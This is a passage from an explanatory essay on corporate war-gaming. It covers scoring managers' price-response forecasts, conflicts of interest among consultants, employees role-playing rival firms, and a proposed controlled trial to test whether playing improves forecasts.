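Companies can score their own games in the same way. Before and after play, each manager writes down the chance that B will match a price cut. Once B has acted, the tester squares the gap between each forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if B matched and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If B matches, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. Comparing the scores from before and after play, over many forecasts, would show whether playing had improved the managers' judgement.

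It is still hard to check whether the recommendation itself was right. If the game persuades A not to cut its price, nobody learns how B would have responded. A could test the cut in a few towns and keep the old price elsewhere, whereas a government can't run a similar trial of a war. But Dubé and colleagues' warning implies that B might ignore a brief local discount and still match a national one.

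Business games still share other weaknesses of military games. The manager who wants the price cut may also pay for the game, and a consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to please that manager. Companies typically play less than once a year, according to *The Perception of Business Wargaming Practices Among Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Professionals*, so most results probably come from a single run.

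Employees also play the rivals. Jan Oliver Schwarz, a professor of strategic foresight, gives the example of Audi managers spending a day as if they worked for BMW, Mercedes or Tesla, and says in an interview with ITONICS that managers can become remarkably competitive in such roles. Their inside knowledge of Audi helps them find flaws in its plan, but makes them less reliable guides to how BMW would respond, because BMW's managers don't have that knowledge.

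Researchers could give two groups of managers the same research on rivals, have only one group play a war game, and compare the groups' forecasts of the rivals' next moves. If reading alone produced correct forecasts half the time and playing raised that to 70%, the trial would need about 93 independent forecasts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single company might need years to collect that many. Consultants with many clients could collect them sooner, and could start by comparing any forecasts in their old files with what the rivals did.
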